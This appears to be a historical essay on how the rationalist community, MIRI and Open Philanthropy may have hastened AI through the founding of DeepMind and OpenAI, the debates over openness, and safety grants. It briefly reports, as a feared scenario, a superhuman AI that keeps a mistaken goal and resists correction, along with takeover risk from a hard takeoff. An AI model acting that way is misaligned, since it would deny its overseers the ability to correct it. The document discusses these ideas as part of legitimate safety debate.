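# How rationalist writers came to judge their own part in speeding up AI

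## The rationalists, MIRI and the ways they may have sped up AI, to 2014

The rationalist community is a network of writers, programmers and researchers that formed in the late 2000s around the web forum LessWrong and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members share an interest in clear reasoning, and many have feared from early on that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans do, and "superintelligence" to mean AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. In the 2000s, few academic researchers took either prospect seriously.

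The companies now building the most capable AI, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, drew ideas, contacts, money and staff from this community. This has led to the charge, which some rationalists make themselves, that the people who most feared AGI helped to bring it closer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had hastened AGI, and Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reports that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

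In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Mallaby, who has written a history of DeepMind, why people who think AI could kill everyone are leading the effort to build it. Mallaby answered that each lab began with the idea of being safer than the one before, and that its founders accept technological risk much as everyone else does. That may explain the people who built AI, but many rationalists instead wrote essays, ran conferences and gave money. Whether any of this changed the pace of AI is a question of cause and effect as well as motive.

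### The community and its institutions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is older than the community around it. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Between 2004 and 2009, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, started an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and gained a donor in Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal. Over roughly the same period, Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI that gave LessWrong much of its vocabulary. The institute took its present name in 2013, and by 2014 Nate Soares, now its president, was co-writing its technical papers.

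The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about dangerous AI to a far larger audience, including Silicon Valley.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, has long overlapped with the rationalists. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the writer notes that readers had asked several times about giving to the Singularity Institute. The writer was interested in the LessWrong crowd partly because so many of them thought analytically about how to do good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, went on to lead Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It paid for much of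 the field of AI safety.

### An institute for building AI

MIRI's original purpose was to build AI soon, not to warn about it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out how to get from the technology of that year to a smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it can decide what to do next. He proposed 2010 as the target date and would have preferred 2005. These dates were his guess at the deadline for getting AI into use before other, more destructive technologies arrived, not a forecast. The Foresight Institute's early notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax exempt status*, gives the nonprofit's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI. MIRI also launched a programming language, Flare, to help build it.

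So the first plan already relied on a race argument, that we should build AI quickly because something worse is coming. It also relied on Yudkowsky's view that he should build AI whether or not moral truths exist. If they exist, he reasoned, a superintelligence will probably discover them and act well. If they don't, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one.

The first step is flawed because a builder could make two equally intelligent machines that pursue different ends, so intelligence by itself does not secure good behaviour. Yudkowsky had seen part of this difficulty by the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long study of how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI, but he did not slow down. He dates the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and worked out what they would have done.

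In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) harshly criticises his earlier willingness to press on with AGI. He had treated a good outcome as something that could be delayed but hardly lost. He had also wanted to protect his status, because a person in AGI circles who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses standing at once. He concluded that he should refuse to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He wrote that a clever argument for taking a risk does nothing to stop the risk from killing you. He singled out the argument that a team which pauses to work on safety will lose to teams that don't care, and admitted that he used to make it.

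Shane Legg, a researcher who would co-found DeepMind two years later, made the same argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that solving safety first and building AGI afterwards was a risky strategy. He thought anyone who worked on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought safety would take longer to solve than AGI would take to build, so anyone who solved safety first was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. Another commenter answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome early, and that outpacing rivals matters only for someone who can offer a better outcome. Rationalists and the AI labs later disagreed over many of the same points.

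Yudkowsky's reversal changed the order of the work but not its goal. As late as about 2013, MIRI's stated plan was for a small team to solve the theory and then build the safe, self-improving AI itself. People who followed MIRI closely still disagree about how literally to take this plan and when MIRI dropped it. In these years MIRI held that nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence safely, and it hoped to be the group that found out. It did not hold that nobody should build superintelligence, which matters to the later arguments.

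### Safety work, capability work and the gap between them

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. As far as the community had a common strategy, it was differential progress, which meant advancing safety work faster than AI's abilities.

To illustrate the idea, suppose that on present trends someone will build AGI in 2040, but researchers won't learn how to align it until 2050, ten years too late. A project that brings alignment forward by five years and AGI by one narrows the gap to six years, so by this standard it did good even though it sped up AI. A project that brings AGI forward by five years and alignment by one widens the gap to fourteen. Judging a project under this strategy therefore means looking at its effect on both dates, and a person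 can admit to speeding up AI somewhat without admitting to failure.

In practice nobody can observe either date, and research does not divide cleanly into the two kinds. A deeper theory of how minds form and pursue goals might help someone align a machine or help someone build one. Even a plain warning has both effects. To explain why AGI would be dangerous, a writer has to persuade readers that it is possible and would be enormously powerful, and some of those readers will want it.

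### Four ways to speed up a technology you fear

The most diffuse way the rationalists may have sped up AI was by spreading the idea of AGI. When hardly anyone respectable discussed AGI, LessWrong and the Singularity Summit gave the subject an audience and a set of arguments. The journalist Keach Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. This kind of influence is very hard to measure, because people already drawn to AGI were also the most likely to find LessWrong.

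Introducing founders to investors leaves better evidence, such as names, a date and sometimes a sum. Giving money directly does too, though retellings tend to inflate the figures. One LessWrong post was titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of MIRI's main supporters, replied that he had not taken part in the first round. His fund had joined the second and third and ended with about 1 per cent of the company. The post's author conceded that readers could think the two men had been the main funders from the start, and edited the post.

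The community also supplied researchers and, later, techniques. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute answered the complaint that few impressive people endorsed its mission. It named Thiel and Tallinn, who had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas and found none. As a smaller sign of outside approval, it added that "a friend of the community" had joined "Google's AGI team" and that another might follow. An organisation that warned about AGI thus counted a hire by an AGI project in its favour. Such a hire might put a cautious person in a useful place, or it might just give the project one more able researcher. The dispute over techniques dates from the following decade and is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate more highly.

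### The introduction to Peter Thiel

The best-documented early case combines several of these. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer from London, met Shane Legg at a lecture on AI safety, as Mallaby told Mounk. In 2010 they went to America to seek money for a company that would build AGI. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's history on the newsletter Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

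In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) drew on an interview with Thiel and concluded that Yudkowsky's word "meant a lot". Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before DeepMind. In Hagey's account, Yudkowsky shaped Thiel's early investments in AI, and Thiel's later conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI, which launched in 2015. If that is right, the same introduction played a part in the history of both DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading labs.

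Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, turned the introduction into an investment. Mallaby said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Nosek got the firm "across the line". By his account, Nosek had backed SpaceX early and was looking for the next Elon Musk. He liked Hassabis immediately, while Thiel was interested but kept his distance. The partners balked because the company insisted on staying in London, so Nosek promised to fly over for the board meetings. Founders Fund paid about $2 million for half the company.

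The firm's enthusiasm faded as the cheques grew and the other partners began asking what the product would be. In the third round it decided at the last minute not to lead, though it still invested. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and, oddly for that date, too mainstream. Google bought the company in 2014. Mallaby puts the price at $650 million and Google's spending on DeepMind's research over the next ten years at close to $10 billion.

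Compared with those sums, $2 million is almost nothing, but it came when an AI program could not reliably recognise a photograph of a cat and, by Mallaby's telling, most people thought the venture was nuts. Early money of that sort is hard to find, so the introduction might have mattered a great deal. It might also have mattered very little. Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17, and Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", so Yudkowsky plainly did not give him the ambition. Legg was already familiar with the Summit, which Thiel helped to fund, and the two founders could perhaps have reached Thiel or Nosek another way.

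### Cause, harm and blame

These guesses are about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened after an action and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. For DeepMind, that includes whether the founders would have found other money, how long that would have taken, and what rival groups would have done in the meantime. If Yudkowsky saved them six months of fundraising, he brought DeepMind forward by at most six months. The effect on AI as a whole could be smaller than that, or larger if DeepMind's earlier start provoked others into competing. The surviving evidence is mostly participants' recollections, some given more than fifteen years after the event. It can establish that the introduction took place and that Thiel valued it, but not what Thiel would have done otherwise.

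People who argue about the record often conflate whether the community sped AI up, whether that did harm, and whether anyone is to blame. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. If the introduction did bring DeepMind about sooner, someone who thinks the first AGI should come from people who worry about safety might call that a benefit, while someone who thinks alignment research needed every available year would call it a loss, even if they agreed about everything that happened in 2010.

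Blame depends on what a person knew and could reasonably have expected. In 2010 no AI lab of the modern kind existed, and a young company whose founders had met at a safety lecture must have looked better than most alternatives. But Legg had publicly told Yudkowsky two years earlier that he did not believe in solving safety before building AGI. Yudkowsky had just published an essay on why that attitude could kill everyone, and he recommended the company anyway. A critic can fairly hold that against him. Still, Legg was one of very few AI researchers who took the danger seriously at all, and anyone who wanted to influence whoever built AGI first had hardly anyone else to recommend.

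## 2015 to 2021: objections to the founding of OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for well-known AI researchers and people who feared AGI. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. Elon Musk attended and soon gave the institute $10 million for such research. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the conference, the letter and the founding of OpenAI that December as signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream. Several rationalists came to see OpenAI's founding as a disaster.

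The rationalist writer Ben Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, traces Musk's worry about AI partly to the arguments of people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Musk at first hoped that a colony on Mars might give humanity somewhere to hide from AI. On a visit to Musk's rocket factory, Hassabis told him that it would follow people to Mars.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a kind of Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The researcher Richard Ngo revisited the email in his 2026 history of the field's mistakes. It had become public through Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit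 over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Altman's reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, except that Altman wanted to beat Google rather than other dangerous technologies. Neither argument accounts for how one more project can change when AGI arrives and how much care its builders take, even if somebody is bound to build it eventually.

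OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Backers including Thiel pledged $1 billion. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected its AI to surpass human intelligence, and promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether this would help a Dr Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs working together would stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else would be far more dangerous.

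### Scott Alexander's case against open AI

Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex, one of the most popular rationalist blogs. He imagined rich people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They pay for a version that anybody can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, and post the plans to every household. A mistake in building the bomb destroys a hemisphere, and somebody makes such a mistake within a week.

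Alexander thought that Altman and Levy were both wrong to focus on who will use a superintelligence, because that assumes somebody can control it. He wrote that he would "cry tears of joy" if Dr Evil managed to control one, because it would be more than we have any right to expect. He proposed thinking instead about a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

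Under full openness, the least careful developer always finishes first. Suppose Dr Good works out how to build a superintelligence three years before Dr Amoral would, and needs two years for testing. If Dr Good keeps the plans to himself, he finishes testing a year before Dr Amoral would work out how to build one. If he publishes them, Dr Amoral can use them immediately, skip the testing, and finish two years before him.

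How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. Alexander took from Bostrom the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to overwhelming in weeks or months. He argued for it mainly from evolution, using a rough scale of animal intelligence on which cows score 90, chimps 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. Almost everything that makes humans powerful appeared near the very top of this scale, and much of it may have come from little more than a bigger brain. A researcher who built an AI as intelligent as a cow might therefore need only to add simulated neurons to reach human intelligence, and more to exceed it. People would then have hardly any time in which they each had a useful AI and could keep one another in check.

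Alexander also worried that people might not be able to control AI. Programs do what programmers wrote, which often differs from what they meant. Google Maps, for example, has given directions that led off a cliff. Google can fix its maps, but an AI smarter than its makers could work out that they had given it the wrong goal, keep the goal anyway and resist correction. Alexander thought that researchers would need to test AI long and carefully while it was only about as intelligent as a cow, and that even then they could not easily tell how it would behave once it was superhuman. If they had already published the plans, he thought, they would lose the chance to do this testing.

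He weighed this against the benefit of openness, which is that it prevents anyone from monopolising AI. He considered the harms a monopoly might do and found most of them too small to justify openness. He pointed out that people had also feared Microsoft's dominance, but competitors overtook it. He added that software is almost free to copy and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. Even if Google somehow took over the world, he would mind that far less than extinction. The one case that frightened him was an AI that could defeat the US military almost overnight and still obeyed its owner. But he argued that if such an AI is possible, a malicious person could use it too, so the research should be kept from such people.

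On Alexander's account, openness is clearly right only if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. He spent most of the essay on the opposite case and much less on the one in between, where AI improves over years, through many released models, without anyone learning to control it reliably. So far, events have been closer to this middle case. Lead time still matters there, because copying leaves a careful lab less time to take precautions. But outsiders also get time to study the published systems and find their flaws, which a hard takeoff would not allow.

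His treatment of misuse is weaker. He more or less assumed that governments would notice a dangerous monopolist and act in time, mainly because of what had happened to Microsoft. Readers who expected governments to be slow, or who feared what a government might itself do with the technology, had reason to worry more about concentrated power than he did.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had helped to start a petition for transparency in AI, answered the essay in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2016). He wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. His argument about takeoff started from the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need. This is a difficulty for the parable, because a Dr Amoral who downloads the plans would still need a supercomputer. Secrecy also makes it hard for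 outsiders to check whether Dr Good has good intentions.

The safety researchers did not agree. That August, Viktoriya Krakovna, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. In *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), she therefore asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The institute had also reprinted Alexander's essay on its site.

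### "Less open" by design

Hassabis also read the essay. According to documents from Musk v. Altman, he sent it to Musk at the start of January 2016, warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had an obvious interest, since OpenAI existed to compete with his own company, but the argument he passed on was Alexander's and did not depend on who ran which lab.

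Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January. Sutskever agreed with Alexander that if there was a hard takeoff and safety took extra work, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build a dangerous AI. He therefore wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy, at least for recruiting. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

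Sutskever's email came three weeks after Altman promised Levy that everyone would have access to whatever OpenAI made. The public did not see it until 2024, so for years critics and supporters argued about a commitment to openness that OpenAI's leaders had privately agreed to limit.

The plan meets part of Alexander's objection, because a lab that stops sharing its work in time never hands over the final design. But the lab has to recognise when the dangerous stage is near, and in the hard takeoff that Sutskever was discussing there might be very little warning. Other groups would also learn from the lab's early papers and be encouraged by them, and they might keep sharing their own work after the lab had stopped. Sutskever seems to have seen the recruiting advantage of openness more clearly than this drawback.

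### Ben Hoffman's dilemma

Hoffman wrote in 2017, just after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and obtained a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. He was puzzled that people who wanted to prevent a disaster had funded something that seemed likely to cause it. Nobody knew whether research at DeepMind and OpenAI led towards superintelligence, so he considered the two possibilities separately.

Suppose first that it did. DeepMind had been the leading lab, far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. Hoffman thought that a credible rival took away that option. If each team fears that the other will release something unsafe, each has a reason to cut its own testing short and sees the other's haste as a further reason to hurry. Competition therefore made DeepMind more dangerous than it was alone. OpenAI's publications would also help newcomers, some of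 whom might not care about safety at all.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI did harm by drawing away money, attention and talent. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. Karnofsky would now spend part of his AI safety time on OpenAI. Newcomers who wanted to work on the long-run problem would find a company doing ordinary AI research at the front of the field.

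He acknowledged that OpenAI employed people who took safety seriously, including Paul Christiano, a former housemate whom he considered one of the most careful thinkers on the subject. He could see the point of good AI research and of good safety research, but not of putting both in one organisation. He had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI risk community and found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that it was a good idea as conceived. He also said that he might change his mind.

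OpenAI's language models turned out to be a step towards much more general AI, which he had thought the less likely outcome. In hindsight, his objection about the race therefore matters more than the one about diverting money. The race objection depends on DeepMind having had a comfortable lead and on Google being willing to let DeepMind use that lead to be more cautious, but he gave no evidence about Google's intentions.

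One commenter thanked Hoffman for saying what many were thinking privately, and suggested that Musk was too high-status for people to tell him he was making a mistake. Another guessed that Musk had founded OpenAI so that he could obstruct it once real danger appeared. If so, the plan ended when he left the board in February 2018. Several commenters who worked in machine learning or followed it thought that the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI, and one of them insisted that OpenAI was doing little research on superintelligence.

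The readers who answered Hoffman, however, spent more effort discussing how AI researchers saw the community than whether anyone should do something about OpenAI. A commenter reported that an acquaintance in a top machine-learning group was more worried about rationalists murdering him than about superintelligence. Hoffman immediately begged readers not to consider violence against AI researchers, because he expected it to make humanity even less safe. An anonymous poster then described receiving death threats, and another user demanded names and proof.

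### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky made his best-known judgement on Twitter, in an argument about the social status of billionaires that LessWrong users were discussing by 9 October 2021. He wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that the net impact of each participant's life was their share of that harm, plus a rounding error. He thought Musk had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" that existed before the launch.

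He explained himself at greater length in a podcast interview in February 2023. He recalled a conference on the danger from AI that Musk had attended, evidently the one in Puerto Rico, and his hope that powerful people had finally noticed. The result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He cried then, late at night, before going back to work. His grief was about more than one company, because he took the launch as a sign of what humanity would choose to do even when some of its most capable people had heard the warning.

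In his account, the harm began when the founders shifted the discussion to the risk that a secretive elite would get AI first. He saw the real problem as nobody knowing how to build AI safely, which meant it would kill everyone no matter who owned it. Labs that see each other as the danger have little reason to slow down together.

Yudkowsky thought openness made matters worse. Musk had once compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said that Musk's remedy had been to put a summoning circle in every household. His argument goes a step further than Alexander's parable. He expects that any workable method of alignment will involve running an AI within deliberate limits, so that it never applies all its power to a task. Anyone with a copy could remove those limits, so he thinks publishing is dangerous even after somebody has solved alignment.

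By 2023 OpenAI had stopped publishing its most important work. Yudkowsky called that an improvement on the "original suicidal vision", but not enough of one, because the company was still generating hype, drawing money into the field and provoking Google. He would have renamed it ClosedAI, because he thought the old name made keeping research private look like greed, and he wanted people to see it as something labs do together so that humanity survives. He did not think secrecy alone would save anyone. In a later remark, quoted in Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, he called OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" but wanted the law to shut down every lab alike.

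His account of Musk's motives is the least convincing part. He said Musk chose openness because Musk's friends were calling him a Luddite. Distrust of Google, which Altman's email points to, is a simpler explanation and fits the founders' public statements.

Yudkowsky says he had held this verdict since 2015 but could only say it plainly once AI had become visibly powerful. That may well be true, but his account of the lost cooperation dates from six to eight years later, whereas Alexander wrote within a week of the launch. Alexander's conversations with people in the field had given him the impression that competition was already heating up, with several teams rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. He wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate attempt by Dr Good to keep pace. He also admitted that he had hoped everyone involved would be "good cooperators". These remarks suggest that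 the hope of cooperation in 2015 was real, and that the cooperation itself was already fragile.

### Was there a race to prevent?

The LessWrong thread *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021) began with a request for the detailed story behind Yudkowsky's tweet, but nobody supplied it. One participant doubted that OpenAI had done much damage to the spirit of cooperation, because they doubted that the labs would have cooperated over the previous six years even without OpenAI.

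A commenter gave the fullest answer on Yudkowsky's side by listing what OpenAI had changed. It had spread the belief that AI researchers ought to publish everything, which would put pressure on any lab that later wanted to be discreet. The world now had two leading AGI labs where it might have had one, and two are much harder to coordinate. OpenAI had also shown that its language models kept getting better as they got bigger. GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, could write fluent text on almost any subject, and its success gave other companies a method and a commercial reason to follow. The commenter presumed all of this would have happened eventually, but thought OpenAI had made it happen sooner.

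The same commenter weakened this verdict by conceding that founding OpenAI may not have been bad if a race was inevitable anyway. The commenter also conceded that the objection is not specific to OpenAI, since it would have been about as bad, or slightly worse, if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. The second point is awkward for Yudkowsky, who had recommended DeepMind to Thiel when it was the new entrant. He could answer that DeepMind in 2010 had no comparable rival and did not promise to give its work away. Still, Google's ownership of DeepMind gave Altman and Musk their reason to start a competing lab.

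Both sides cite the fact that DeepMind already existed. Hoffman took it to mean that a single careful leader was possible and that OpenAI spoiled that chance. OpenAI's defenders take it to mean that the race had already begun, and some of them argue that without OpenAI the second lab would have been a less safety-minded group at Facebook, Microsoft or a trading firm. The history of the technology partly supports the defenders. The large companies were publishing research and releasing software before 2015, so OpenAI did not create the habit of openness, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based, in 2017. OpenAI has a stronger claim to have shown what happens when a transformer is made very large, and its critics can reasonably say that this saved its rivals some time.

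It is less clear how much OpenAI sped up the field, and whether that was bad. One participant pointed out that OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind. If scaling up language models does lead to AGI, DeepMind could have gone from discovering this to building AGI faster than OpenAI, leaving everyone else less time to react. OpenAI's early demonstration might therefore have been a useful warning, even though it sped up the field.

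Another participant argued that openness could slow a race, because a lab that knows what its competitors have, and expects them to publish, can pause without fearing that it has fallen years behind. The United States and Russia likewise relied on verification to reduce their nuclear arsenals. A critic replied that leading labs can share information with one another without publishing it to everyone, which adds competitors. The defender of openness answered that trust takes years to build, so labs should start sharing before any of them is close to winning. Neither cited an example of AI labs doing what they recommended.

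### Why were safety people not more alarmed?

By the autumn of 2021 OpenAI had a for-profit arm, $1 billion from Microsoft, and fewer safety researchers after Christiano and the group that founded Anthropic left. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user asked readers why they weren't "freaking out", and what would make them start if GPT-3 had not. The user suggested that people who were serious might stop endorsing non-safety jobs at OpenAI, organise Microsoft employees against funding it, or persuade other labs not to hire anyone still in a non-safety role there after January 2022. The user was not advocating these steps, but wanted to know why nobody else was.

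The post also applied Yudkowsky's verdict to the movement itself. If the launch was that harmful, then people who had played even a small part in popularising AI safety, and so in bringing OpenAI about, might have done more harm than good. This reasoning applies only to people who actually made OpenAI more likely, but Yudkowsky cannot easily exempt himself entirely, since his arguments had helped to alarm Musk. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had raised a similar possibility in an interview that year. He cited the writer Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, but said he had not seen the movement grapple with the possibility much.

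People kept quiet partly for social reasons. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 replied that people with inside experience and a bad impression felt constrained in what they could say publicly and also had conflicts of interest. In the LessWrong thread, Anna Salamon, who had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI, said that she used to keep quiet. She had acted as if some benevolent conspiracy knew which conversations would help, and she no longer had much faith in it. Lincoln Quirk, also in the thread, still preferred private meetings. He expected a public quarrel to turn into a culture war and make OpenAI's staff, many of whom came from the community, stop listening. An OpenAI employee of more than five years disagreed with him and welcomed the discussion, though the subject had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious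 countless times".

Others were calm because they thought better of OpenAI. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that OpenAI had reduced the danger overall. He thought it had given the public something concrete to argue about by releasing products that were helpful but visibly fallible. He also found that it had behaved much as it had said it would. His view of the releases was nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's, who had complained about the hype around them.

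Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, published a more limited defence in August 2022, a list of common beliefs about the company sorted into true and false. He rejected the claims that its leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of the danger of a race, and that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He agreed that the company was trying to build AGI directly, that most of its researchers worked on capabilities, and that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk. Hilton was correcting beliefs about OpenAI as it was in 2022 and did not argue that founding it had been wise, so a critic like Hoffman, who had never doubted that OpenAI employed sincere safety researchers, could accept every item on the list.

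## 2016 to 2017: Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The $30 million grant that puzzled Hoffman ran for three years from 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote publicly that it expected the benefit to come mainly from the resulting partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky's seat on the board would give him a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Five years earlier, Karnofsky had argued publicly against giving money to MIRI, whose warnings about AI he now largely accepted.

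### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good choice for donors, and he gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

Karnofsky started with MIRI's plan. He imagined that it had designed a superintelligence it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument and found no flaw. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if MIRI then switched the machine on. He thought a small mistake about human values, or in the machine's model of the world, would be enough to cause one, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

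Karnofsky also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is an example, since it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Programmers can usually separate calculating from acting, so he expected that people could build AGI as a tool. He thought MIRI increased the danger by encouraging a focus on agents. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about MIRI's past competence as an organisation.

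Karnofsky recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that, since 2007, he had been influenced most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, even more than by these arguments. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. His best guess was that these counterarguments were about the difference between tools and agents.

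Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no definite reason for dismissing them. Before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky skimmed it, thought it made much the same case as MIRI but more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics' objections weak, and none of the critics used his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that there were no strong counterarguments. Meanwhile, progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, had made agents look easier to build than he had thought.

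By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger from AI than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant that year, to the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky (2016) summarized all this in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September 2016. On the same day MIRI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy was giving it $500,000.

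### What MIRI received

Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI was the largest MIRI had ever received, and about a quarter of its annual budget. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it after an unusually thorough review.

The review covered "agent foundations", MIRI's attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner would think and act. MIRI picked five recent results, and four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, shared the reading with eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three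 years. The advisers thought the research especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its work had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss it. If that was right, their low opinion is weak evidence about whether the work had made progress. Open Philanthropy accepted that few people were qualified to judge, and it gave MIRI a grant partly because of this uncertainty. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem, and to compensate the staff for the time they had spent on the review. Richard Ngo emphasises this "participation grant" in his 2026 history, but Open Philanthropy had written that compensation for the review would not have justified the full amount.

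Other organisations received more. The figures below for the Future of Life Institute, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the university groups come from Ngo.

| Recipient | Year | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | about $1 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | about $5 million |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years |
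| University groups | 2017 | almost $10 million |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |

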